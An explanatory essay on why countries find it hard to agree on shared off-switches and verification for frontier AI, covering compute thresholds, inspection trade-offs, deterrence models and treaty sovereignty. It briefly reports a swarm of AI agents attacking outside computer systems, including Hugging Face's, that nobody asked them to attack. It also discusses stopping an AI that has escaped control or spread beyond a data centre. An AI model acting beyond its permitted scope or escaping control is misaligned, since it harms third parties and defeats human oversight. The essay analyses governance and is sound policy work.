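# Why shared off-switches and verification schemes for AI are hard to establish between countries

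## What would a shared off-switch and a verification scheme consist of?

A shared off-switch for artificial intelligence would be a standing arrangement among countries to stop specified AI activities when an agreed authority gives the order. An accompanying verification scheme would give each country good grounds to believe that the others were keeping the rules. Both concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. No such international regime exists, but researchers have drafted treaties for one, and during 2026 senior people at the leading AI companies began asking governments for some of the same measures.

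### Compute and chips

Developers train a model by running a program that feeds it vast quantities of text and other data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's answers improve. They usually then train it further on narrower tasks, which is called post-training. Running the finished model is called inference. Training and inference both require compute, a word that covers the equipment (chips, data centres, electricity) and the amount of calculation it performs.

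That amount is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation; FLOP/s measures speed. Analysts compare clusters of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. At half its peak speed in the low-precision arithmetic common in training, one H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that rate, sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Ten thousand would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours.

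*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty with two compute thresholds, or limits on the computation used in a training run. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban is strict enough that it would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility.

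The UN Scientific Advisory Board's short briefing paper, *Verification of Frontier AI*, gives five reasons to focus on chips rather than data or algorithms, which also matter to AI progress. Frontier training requires a great deal of compute. Large clusters are hard to hide. Whoever controls the chips can keep others from using them, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, few firms are involved, and TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that few firms supply the earlier stages of production either. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

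Controls on computing power become less effective over time, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take a tenth as much in a little over two years, and inspectors would have to watch much smaller clusters. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, point out that limits on training also do little about a dangerous model that already exists, so governments would have to restrict inference too. Restricting inference matters more now than when they wrote, because AI systems do a growing share of AI research, and that work uses inference.

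### Four kinds of stopping

People use "off-switch" for at least four different things, and the difficulty rises steeply from one to the next.

A government can stop an individual model if it has authority over the company that controls it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, while its other models kept running. Fortune (2026) reported that access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls. The order worked quickly because one company controlled the models and had to obey one government. An open-weight model can't be stopped this way because its developer has published the weights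 for anyone to copy.

Cutting the power to a data centre is cruder, because it stops harmless systems along with dangerous ones. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort that stays reliable when subtler monitoring is inconclusive, since an operator can cut power to all the chips in a building from a single point. It fails if the AI has already spread beyond the building. For an AI that has spread across personal computers, Barnett and colleagues suggest only research into measures such as blacking out parts of the electrical grid or using electromagnetic-pulse weapons, and they are unsure that anything would work.

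Disabling chips remotely would need a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature in or attached to the chip that limits or authorises its use. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave such controls their lowest rating for technological readiness, which covers technologies without working prototypes. They gave data-centre-level controls their highest rating.

A worldwide halt is a policy that would use the other three as tools, since no device could bring it about alone. It would have to cover every country with enough hardware to continue AI development. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

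### Building the capacity before deciding to use it

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) gives the fullest account of the idea. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, and believe that the current course of AI development will probably end in catastrophe, including human extinction. They compare four futures: a race by the US government for dominance, continued light regulation, a stand-off in which states threaten to sabotage each other's projects, and "Off Switch and Halt", which they favour.

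In that scenario, the off-switch is the technical, legal and institutional apparatus that a legitimate authority could use to stop dangerous AI development and deployment everywhere for years, and a halt is the use of it. Barnett and Scher conceded in 2025 that governments lacked the will to halt, so their main request was only that governments keep the option open. A government could help build the apparatus without committing to use it, and one that doubts the extinction argument might still want a way to deal with terrorists or a runaway system. The switch could have levels, from a short pause on one kind of activity to a moratorium lasting decades. A halt might have three stages, starting with an emergency response, followed by a pause of months or years to buy time, and then a long moratorium.

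The argument for building an off-switch is attractive because rivals would have to agree on much less than they would for a halt. But a state that helps build the switch must declare its chips and let foreigners check the declaration from the first day, even if nobody ever orders a halt. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that no detailed design exists. They leave open which authority should hold the switch, how to balance the risk of false alarms against the risk of pressing it too late, and how to keep someone from seizing it for authoritarian ends.

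### The parts of a regime

A working regime would have four parts.

The rules state what the parties may not do, such as train a model above a compute threshold, and verification checks that they comply. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a verification authority as a technical body that would employ the inspectors and that signatory countries might staff jointly. Information sharing covers what states tell each other unprompted, such as that a model has escaped its developer's control or acquired a dangerous skill. These warnings depend on the candour of the party with something embarrassing to report, whereas an inspector can count chips without it. Finally, some body has to judge the evidence, give orders and penalise those who ignore them. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, this is an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China.

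Institutionalising these arrangements means giving them standing legal authority, permanent staff, their own funding, and duties that bind the next government as well as the present one. The June order against Anthropic is an example of a stop ordered without these things. The government's letter gave no details of the danger, and officials and the company settled the matter in two weeks of talks. Anthropic obeyed but objected that governments should block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute.

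Staff and money are scarce even at the national level. In August 2026 IFP, an American think tank, estimated that barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification, by an optimistic count. It found no organisation with a mandate to have the technology ready when governments need it. IFP proposed a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy to fill that gap, and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body.

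### Why demand rose in 2026

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the people who wanted to slow AI were until recently mostly sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres. In late July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The first count of signatories was 1,134 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and it later reached 1,386. Signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and the chief executive of Anthropic.

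The signatories worry that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the signatories did not call for a halt or even a pause.

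They also left the word "pacing" vague enough to cover many policies, which is IFP's main complaint. IFP's own version would name the riskiest activities in automated research, set thresholds for them, and move chips and researchers into safety work or useful applications once a project crossed a threshold. IFP adds that without better verification technology, governments would have to fall back on mass inspections or closed data centres, and pacing would in practice mean pausing.

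Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI was increasingly building its own successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, among them those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He proposed three steps:

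1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that proves possible and with due regard to the difficulty of verifying compliance.

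Only the last step needs an international regime, and Amodei worded it the most cautiously. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, so he does not want an off-switch in that sense. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself when the man proposing to limit its pace runs the leading company and is preparing to take it public. This objection is strongest against the second step, in which companies would help set their own limits.

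Governments have made a little progress. The White House has endorsed embedded evaluators in an agreement with the industry and arranged a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed both measures, but neither gives anyone the right to inspect or close a foreign data centre.

### From a declared training run to a shutdown order

To see how the parts would have to work together, suppose a treaty with Scher and colleagues' thresholds is in force, and a company in a member state declares a training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP on 1,000 H100-equivalents. At the speed given earlier, the run should take about six days.

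The run falls between the two thresholds, so the company needs permission. For this requirement to work, the treaty must define what counts as one training run, and the authority must have a register of chips and the power to refuse permission. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a useful second check, in which the firm renting out the chips provides access only after confirming that the developer has notified the authorities.

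In the check on the seventh day, instruments at the data centre show that the cluster is still drawing full power. The company explains that training has finished and that the chips are now serving customers. A power reading alone may not show whether this is true, so inspectors ask for recomputation, which means rerunning a sample of the recorded work to see whether it gives the recorded result. They need instruments that both sides trust, and access to the records on terms that protect the company's trade secrets. IFP judges that none of the main verification technologies is mature.

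The inspectors also have to work quickly. If the company is still training, it will pass 10²⁴ FLOP on the twelfth day, which leaves them less than a week. With 10,000 chips, they would have about 14 hours.

If the sample does not match, the inspectors report a probable violation, and the technical body must turn their report into a finding. This requires an agreed standard of proof and a dispute procedure that lets the company's government answer the charge before the deadline. The Executive Council then decides, and if the company is American or Chinese, the accused state sits on the Council.

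A shutdown order goes to the host government, since only it has police and courts there. The government needs a domestic law that lets it close a private facility to carry out an international decision. The operator cuts the power, and inspectors stay to confirm that the chips remain off. If the government refuses, the draft treaty provides for diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, followed by any other means the remaining members are prepared to use to disrupt the project.

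## Why do rival states hold back even when they fear the same danger?

The American and Chinese governments could both believe that unrestrained AI development might end in catastrophe and still refuse to stop it. Each may prefer mutual restraint to a race. But each does best by racing in secret while the other holds back, and worst when the reverse happens. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side can see what the other is doing, racing is the better choice for each whatever the other does, so both race even though they may have preferred mutual restraint.

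The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts illustrative numbers on the dilemma. They give the value of each outcome to one of the two countries:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country races | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Racing raises a country's payoff from 2.5 to 3.2 if its rival pauses, and from 0.6 to 1.0 if its rival races. If both countries race for this reason, each gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if both paused.

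Leaders in both countries have indicated that they see themselves in an AI arms race, according to *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). Yet a runaway system or an AI-assisted biological attack could harm both countries wherever it began.

### How likely must detection be?

The prospect of getting caught can change the choice. Let G be what a state gains, compared with complying, if it cheats and nobody finds out in time. Let L be what it loses, again compared with complying, if the others catch it while they can still respond. If the chance of timely detection is p, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. A state that goes by this average will comply when the sum is zero or less, which means that

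p ≥ G / (G + L).

With the payoffs in the table, undetected cheating raises a country's payoff from 2.5 to 3.2, a gain (G) of 0.7. Getting caught drops it to the 1.0 of an open race, a loss (L) of 1.5. A 32% chance of catching a violation in time is then enough to deter cheating. If G were three times L, inspectors would need at least a 75% chance, and if it were nine times L, they would need 90%.

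That figure is low because G is small. A decisive technology, one whose first owner could dominate the others for good, would make G enormous. L would not grow to match, because the injured side would mainly respond by racing again, which only puts the cheat back where it would have been without an agreement. Goldstein and Salib argue in Lawfare that the AI race is misguided, but they write that those in it believe the winner will "rule the world" and the runner-up could face annihilation if a war broke out. Fast technological change also makes the required p harder to reach, since a violation discovered too late counts as undetected.

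Winning the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) may benefit a state less than the competitors think. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, the political scientist James Fearon argues that such AI would not overturn nuclear deterrence. No state could test a disarming first strike in real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys, randomised movements and other ways of delivering its warheads. Even a country with a huge technological advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, the gain from winning is large but limited, and imperfect inspection might be enough to sustain an agreement.

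However, governments act on what they believe G to be. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that fear of a rival's breakthrough could provoke a preventive attack even if the breakthrough were not technically possible. He advises the leading country not to oversell the military potential of advanced AI when its rival is insecure, but concedes that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to oversell it.

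### When proof of compliance is itself dangerous

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating is not enough to explain why arms control is rare. A state that wants to prove its good faith can open its territory to inspectors. With enough access, they would notice a violation immediately, and neither side would have to trust the other. Yet in 2016 states spent about 2.2% of world output on their militaries, mostly without agreed limits.

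Coe and Vaynman argue that states hold back because the access that proves compliance also reveals other information. In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter the first state from cheating, but not so much that the second would rather use what it learns to attack or to arm more effectively. A deal is possible only if the least monitoring that deters cheating is no more than the most the inspected state can safely allow.

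The more a state could gain by cheating, the more inspection its rival needs before it can trust an agreement. How much inspection a state will accept depends on what else the inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, which inspectors could check at a few large plants, with a ban on making it into weapons, which might require access to many military bases. A government that keeps a great deal secret from its own public and from foreigners will also accept less inspection than one whose affairs are already public. In a US-China agreement, the same inspection could therefore harm one side more than the other.

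In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Suppose that one state could acquire a decisive weapon quickly and the other could respond only slowly. Under perfect monitoring, the second state would learn of the attempt at once and could respond as fast as it would have without a deal. Signing would therefore leave it no worse off, and both states would save the cost of racing as long as the deal held. So a strong temptation to cheat (a large G) does not by itself rule out an agreement on AI, but it does when the inspections needed to offset it reveal too much beyond compliance.

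Coe and Vaynman trace this trade-off through the interwar years, the Cold War and Iraq's weapons programmes. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes it as present in every agreement with verification provisions, but more severe in some than in others. The important question for AI is therefore how severe the trade-off is.

### What would an AI inspector learn?

Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think the risk of inspections exposing secrets is about as severe as it can be for AI. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is used throughout the economy. The International Atomic Energy Agency could inspect nuclear power stations without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. But an inspector who examined AI models closely enough to tell what they were for might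 see algorithms, training data and plans for their use, which have both military and commercial value.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists what a monitor might ask for just to check that a training run stayed below a compute threshold: the number of chips, how they are connected, how busy they are, the traffic between them and details of the workload. From these the monitor could work out how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks lie. It could also learn which buildings are used for national-security work and how a laboratory organises its most valuable process.

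The main risks of inspection are the theft of model weights and the targeting of data centres. An inspector who copied the weights would have the product of the entire training run, which the rival could then run or build on. Knowing the layout of a data centre, including its power and cooling, would also help the rival disable it. Coe and Vaynman list intelligence for limited strikes among the things inspectors might gather.

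The obvious remedy is to use secure hardware or cryptography to design checks that reveal whether a state is complying and little else. Daley calls this property filterability and considers it unproven against a determined state. Even a narrow report can reveal more when analysts combine it with satellite images, hiring records and electricity use. An inspected state must also consider what future AI could extract from the data it shares now. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a state to share less, the remaining uncertainty leads critics to demand more proof, and that demand revives the fear of spying. Better analytical tools can therefore make agreement harder even as they improve detection.

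Vaynman and Volpe conclude that the security risks of transparency "inevitably" outweigh the benefits of restraint. That is a stronger claim than Coe and Vaynman's theory supports, because in the theory the outcome depends on the rule and the site. Vaynman and Volpe are thinking mainly of rules about what AI may be used for, which an inspector can hardly check without looking inside the systems. Checking a rule about the size of training runs requires much less access. The clusters are large industrial installations, and Daley places them somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to distinguish and count, and biological laboratories, which are not. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly argues that detailed regulation of mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons, faces severe political obstacles, but that research done now could reduce both the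 cost of other kinds of verification and the security worries they raise.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies act as a cartel and keep military AI visibly separate, for instance on distinct hardware. This would make it easier to check compliance with some future limits, but it would do little about a civilian company training a dangerous general-purpose model.

### How long could a pause last?

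Coe and Vaynman treat the security risk of monitoring as decisive and its expense as negligible. Gan instead asks how long a pause could last if inspection required resources but posed no security risk. Gan's model is a way to test proposals such as Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China pause frontier development for five years.

The model begins with a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to learn from it, and the follower must cover the last stretch mostly by itself. It therefore needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. With the follower's research at a constant speed, the catch-up time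 is

T = ln(1 + u) / δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. The more the follower has relied on diffusion, the longer T is compared with the original lead.

Now suppose that both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes. The leader has until the follower catches up to find out and restart. This is the response window, and it begins at 12 months if restarting takes no time. Gan treats monitoring as a stream of possible discoveries arriving at an average rate of m per month while a country cheats. The chance of a discovery within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Setting this against the 32% that deterrence requires gives

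m ≥ 0.383 / w.

With a 12-month window, the monthly detection rate m must be about 0.032, which means inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a violation. That rate is high enough to make cheating not worth the risk, though a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of succeeding.

Monitoring costs money, and no country will spend more on it than it gains from the agreement. In the example, each country gains 1.5 more from mutual restraint than from a race, and monitoring that makes m discoveries per month costs each country 27m. The most they would pay for is 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries per month. At that rate, the window must be at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or about 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

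The agreement then becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. Neither country improves its models during the pause, but both keep adding chips, and in the example compute doubles every six months. A secret programme launched later starts from the same capability with more hardware, so it catches up sooner. The window shrinks from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two. It falls below the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating outweighs the agreement's benefits, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

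The result is very sensitive to the price of monitoring and to delays in restarting:

| Cost of monitoring | Critical window | Last workable month, immediate restart | Last workable month, two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.45 months | 31.8 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 6.89 months | 18.9 | 10.9 |
| Double | 13.79 months | never | never |

At half the cost and with an immediate restart, the agreement holds until month 31.8. The model no longer applies at that point, because the leader would restart on schedule at month 36 before the follower could catch up. At double the cost, an agreement can't begin because it would need a window longer than the 12 months available.

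Other changes matter as much. If compute doubled every three months, the limit would fall to month 10.9. By the same equations, a treaty that also froze the stock of chips would stop the window from shrinking, but both sides would have more to give up and more to inspect. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, the initial window would be only 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the baseline cost, though one could at half that cost. A verified commitment by both countries to do the same safety research would extend the limit to month 25.5 because it would make the pause more valuable.

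These dates are not forecasts. Gan took the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up from the AI Futures Project's scenario and chose the payoffs and monitoring cost as illustrations. The model has no false alarms and treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat in itself. In the example, a follower that cheats from the first day gets ahead for a while, but the leader restarts at month 36 and still reaches the most advanced stage first. If only reaching that stage first counted, this kind of cheating would not be decisive.

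Gan counts the resources spent on monitoring but leaves out the security risk of transparency. This is the model's largest omission, and Coe and Vaynman consider that risk decisive. Including the harm from exposed secrets would bring every date in the table forward, and the bottom row shows how little room there is. Gan also accepts a deterrent that many governments would find too weak. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring that the two countries would pay for gives a 49% chance of catching a breakout in time. A government that insisted on 90% would need about three and a half times as much monitoring.

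### Does a shared danger help?

One reason for optimism is that agreement is easier when there are few players and they share a large stake, as would be the case in a pause between two leading AI powers. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the technical means for a joint slowdown already exist. It contends that China would have strong incentives to accept if the United States slowed its own development and offered a reciprocal audit. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, likewise argues that AI control needs more time, which the two countries could create together.

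The National Institute for Public Policy, another American think tank, takes the opposite view of China's interests. It argues that China knows it is behind in foundation models and hardware, and so benefits from slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. This is the follower's temptation in Gan's model. That temptation is a reason to demand inspection, but it doesn't show that an inspected agreement would fail, because a follower that fears a catastrophe also has something to lose from a race.

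Greater danger does not always make agreement easier, though. In the example so far, a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. When Gan substitutes the 80% risk that the scenario's own race implies, the leader would at first rather tolerate cheating than double the danger by restarting the race. The threat to restart is then empty, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race survivable, which makes the threat believable. At the baseline monitoring cost, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Two governments terrified of racing can't easily use it as a punishment, so they would need some other penalty from the start.

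### The argument for keeping a lead

Many American policymakers would rather stay ahead than negotiate restraint. Anthropic made the case for this in *2028*, published in May 2026. It argued that the political systems that build the most capable AI will shape its rules, and that an authoritarian government could use it for surveillance and repression on a scale human enforcers could never manage. The company thought the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months with tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models. It also argued that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate, so talks with China would go best from a position of strength.

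Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips it wants to restrict, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives. Gan's model gives it some support, because a leader with more time to respond can risk more restraint. In the model, halving the rate of diffusion, roughly the aim of better algorithm protection, lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly argues that the United States, with about ten times as much compute as China, can adopt some domestic safety rules without losing its lead.

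However, a lead makes an agreement less attractive to the country behind. If the leader could expect 60% of the control after an open race instead of half, the follower would have less to gain from restraint, and the limit in Gan's example would fall from month 18.9 to month 2.9. The leader may lose interest too. Daley observes that a country expecting its lead to become a lasting monopoly has no reason to join even a scheme of mutual warning, because warnings would help its rival respond. A lead is therefore most useful to negotiators when it is long enough to give the leader time to respond and neither side thinks it will last. Four months after Anthropic published its case, its chief executive was proposing to limit the pace of AI and try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

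### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A third possibility is deterrence, which needs no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that a great power would disable a rival's AI project before it produced a system capable of dominating that power or one that might escape control, perhaps with a cyberattack and in the extreme with missiles. If every government knows this, none has much reason to start such a project. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on sabotage before a project succeeds and can work even if nobody learns who the saboteur was.

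Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND that a state loses its programme whether it halts the work itself or a rival sabotages it. If sabotage leaves the racing state no worse off than restraint would have, L in the deterrence condition is close to zero, and the chance of detection must be close to 100% for deterrence to work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would itself make racing less attractive, because the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres and would face escalating responses as its intentions became plain. That raises L only if rivals are prepared to escalate.

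MAIM also depends on each side seeing what the other is doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and American analysts mistaking this for a push towards superintelligence. The United States sabotages the harmless project, and China retaliates. Analysts could also make the opposite error, watching data centres and missing a breakthrough in algorithms. Work scattered over many laboratories is harder to follow, and sudden progress could leave no time to act. Spying to judge a rival's progress also looks much like spying to steal its methods. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the proposed red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and that sabotage may be unable to stop progress.

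Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to intervene. They also think deterrence could lead to verification, because governments that fear a mistaken attack would have a reason to let each other inspect their AI projects.

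That route runs into Coe and Vaynman's ceiling. Barnett and Scher note that MAIM requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists, yet open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. A government under threat of sabotage has reason to conceal, disperse and fortify its data centres, which makes them harder to inspect. It also has more to fear from inspectors, since its rival could use a register of chip locations to choose targets.

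## What sovereignty would a state have to give up?

Governments that oppose international control of AI usually cite sovereignty, a state's right to make and enforce the law on its own territory without outside permission. A treaty with inspections and an off-switch would require at least five different concessions of sovereignty. States made some of these concessions decades ago for chemicals and nuclear materials but have hardly ever made the others.

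### From admitting inspectors to losing a vote

The most familiar concession is to admit foreign inspectors. Under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague visit private factories as well as military sites. China lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect some of its civilian nuclear plants. Such visits create a security risk for the state, while companies face disruption and the possible loss of trade secrets.

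Inspectors need something to check, so governments must also report on private firms. Chemical companies already declare what they produce, and some AI developers have had to report to their own governments. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), mentions an executive order by President Biden that required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A treaty would differ from that order mainly because a rival government would see the reports, or at least the conclusions that inspectors drew from them.

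How much a compute limit would restrict domestic industry and research depends on where the threshold is set. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. At the training speed assumed earlier, a single H100 would pass the lowest of these in about 12 days, so a limit set there would affect universities and small firms almost everywhere. Passing the highest in the same time would take 10,000 H100s, which only large organisations have.

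The U.S. Senate (1997) approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on the condition that the president certify every year that the limits on the most tightly controlled chemicals were not significantly harming the legitimate business of American chemical, biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms. No president could honestly certify that about a cap on frontier training, which would restrict the central business of some of the country's most valuable companies.

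States have much less precedent for letting outsiders stop an activity on their own soil. Chemical inspectors can report a violation but can't close a factory. Scholefield and colleagues would give an international network of government AI safety institutes authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Other proposals in their review would reserve all training above a threshold for a joint international laboratory. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would send shutdown orders to the host government, which would keep its police powers but lose its discretion over when to use them. A remote switch in the chips could bypass the host government. The host country would bear most of the losses from a shutdown, including lost investment and, after a false alarm, time lost to rivals that had kept running.

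Harack mentions one institution that pooled resources close to the core of state power, the European Coal and Steel Community. It was founded in the early 1950s, and its High Authority could impose production quotas on private companies in six countries. France and West Germany joined within a few years of fighting each other, but by then they were on the same side of the Cold War, which makes them a poor model for the United States and China.

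States are also reluctant to be bound by a vote they have lost. A single vote against an amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention is enough to defeat it. The U.S. Senate ordered the American representative to attend every amendment conference and vote for or against, so that no amendment could pass because the United States had abstained. It also required the president to bring any adopted amendment back to the Senate as a new treaty.

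AI rules would need changing far more often. One draft treaty in the review by Scholefield and colleagues has its members meet at least once a year to reconsider the compute threshold, and some researchers want revisions every couple of months. If each revision were an amendment, the Senate could be voting on AI treaties several times a year. Negotiators could instead put the threshold in a technical annex that members can change more easily. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such annexes, and the Senate asked only for notice, a report and consultation when members propose adding a chemical to one. An annex would let members update the rules as the technology changes, but a state might then have to enforce a threshold it had voted against.

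### How the United States let chemical inspectors in

An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty. In April 1997, more than four years after the United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, seven more than necessary. The Senate attached 28 conditions, which Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, described as "covering virtually every issue of interest and concern". Congress passed the implementing act in October 1998, and President Clinton's order putting it into operation took effect in June 1999, almost six and a half years after the signing.

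Much of the act, now in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, deals with searches. The owner of a site may refuse to admit inspectors "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then ask a judge for a warrant. A routine inspection requires an administrative warrant, which a judge must issue promptly if the government shows that the visit follows the rules on purpose, selection and frequency. A challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects a violation, requires a criminal search warrant, so the government must show probable cause and describe precisely what the inspectors will search.

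Congress also protected trade secrets. Unless the Convention requires it, inspectors may not examine a company's research, pricing, personnel or patent data. Under the U.S. Code, agreements with individual plants also list the computers, records and areas that are off limits. A company that believes an inspection exposed a trade secret can sue the U.S. government, which has waived its immunity from such suits. Once the company makes a plausible case, the government must disprove it or pay damages.

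The U.S. Code sets severe penalties for leaking. If an inspector's actions force the United States to pay, that inspector faces at least ten years of financial and trade sanctions. A foreign government that knowingly encouraged a leak faces at least five years of sanctions, although the president can waive them. An inspector whose deliberate leak led to such a payment is also barred from entering the United States, along with their spouse and young children.

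Two further exemptions limit what inspectors can establish. The Senate required the president to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a laboratory abroad, and Congress repeated the ban in the act. Congress also let the president refuse any inspection that he determines may threaten national security, according to the U.S. Code. The Senate had not asked for this power in any of its 28 conditions. This power is hard to reconcile with the Convention, which lets a country shield sensitive equipment during a challenge inspection but still requires it to give inspectors access.

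Despite these reservations, the United States ratified the Convention in 1997. The Senate approved it while noting the intelligence agencies' "low level of confidence" in their ability to check compliance. But the Convention did not require the United States to give up anything it badly wanted, whereas a cap on frontier AI would.

### The same terms in an AI treaty

Some of these obstacles come from the Constitution, which requires the two-thirds vote for treaties, protects people and companies from unreasonable searches, and entitles owners to compensation when the government takes their property. The ban on exporting samples, the excluded categories of data and the president's power of refusal were choices that Congress could make differently next time.

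The power to refuse inspections would do the most damage to a verification scheme. Almost any large AI data centre could plausibly affect national security, and if the US president could refuse an inspection on that ground, China would want the same right. Each government could then keep inspectors out of the buildings where a violation would matter most. The other side would become suspicious after a refusal, but would not know whether the building held a forbidden training run or an ordinary military secret.

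If a ban like the one on exporting samples kept American computing records in the country, inspectors would have to rerun the recorded computations on American soil. Harack proposes a data centre that both sides have verified and that can process confidential records without exposing them. Under such a ban, a single centre in a neutral country could not check American records. Each country could host its own centre, but its rival would then have to trust machines on the territory of the state it was checking.

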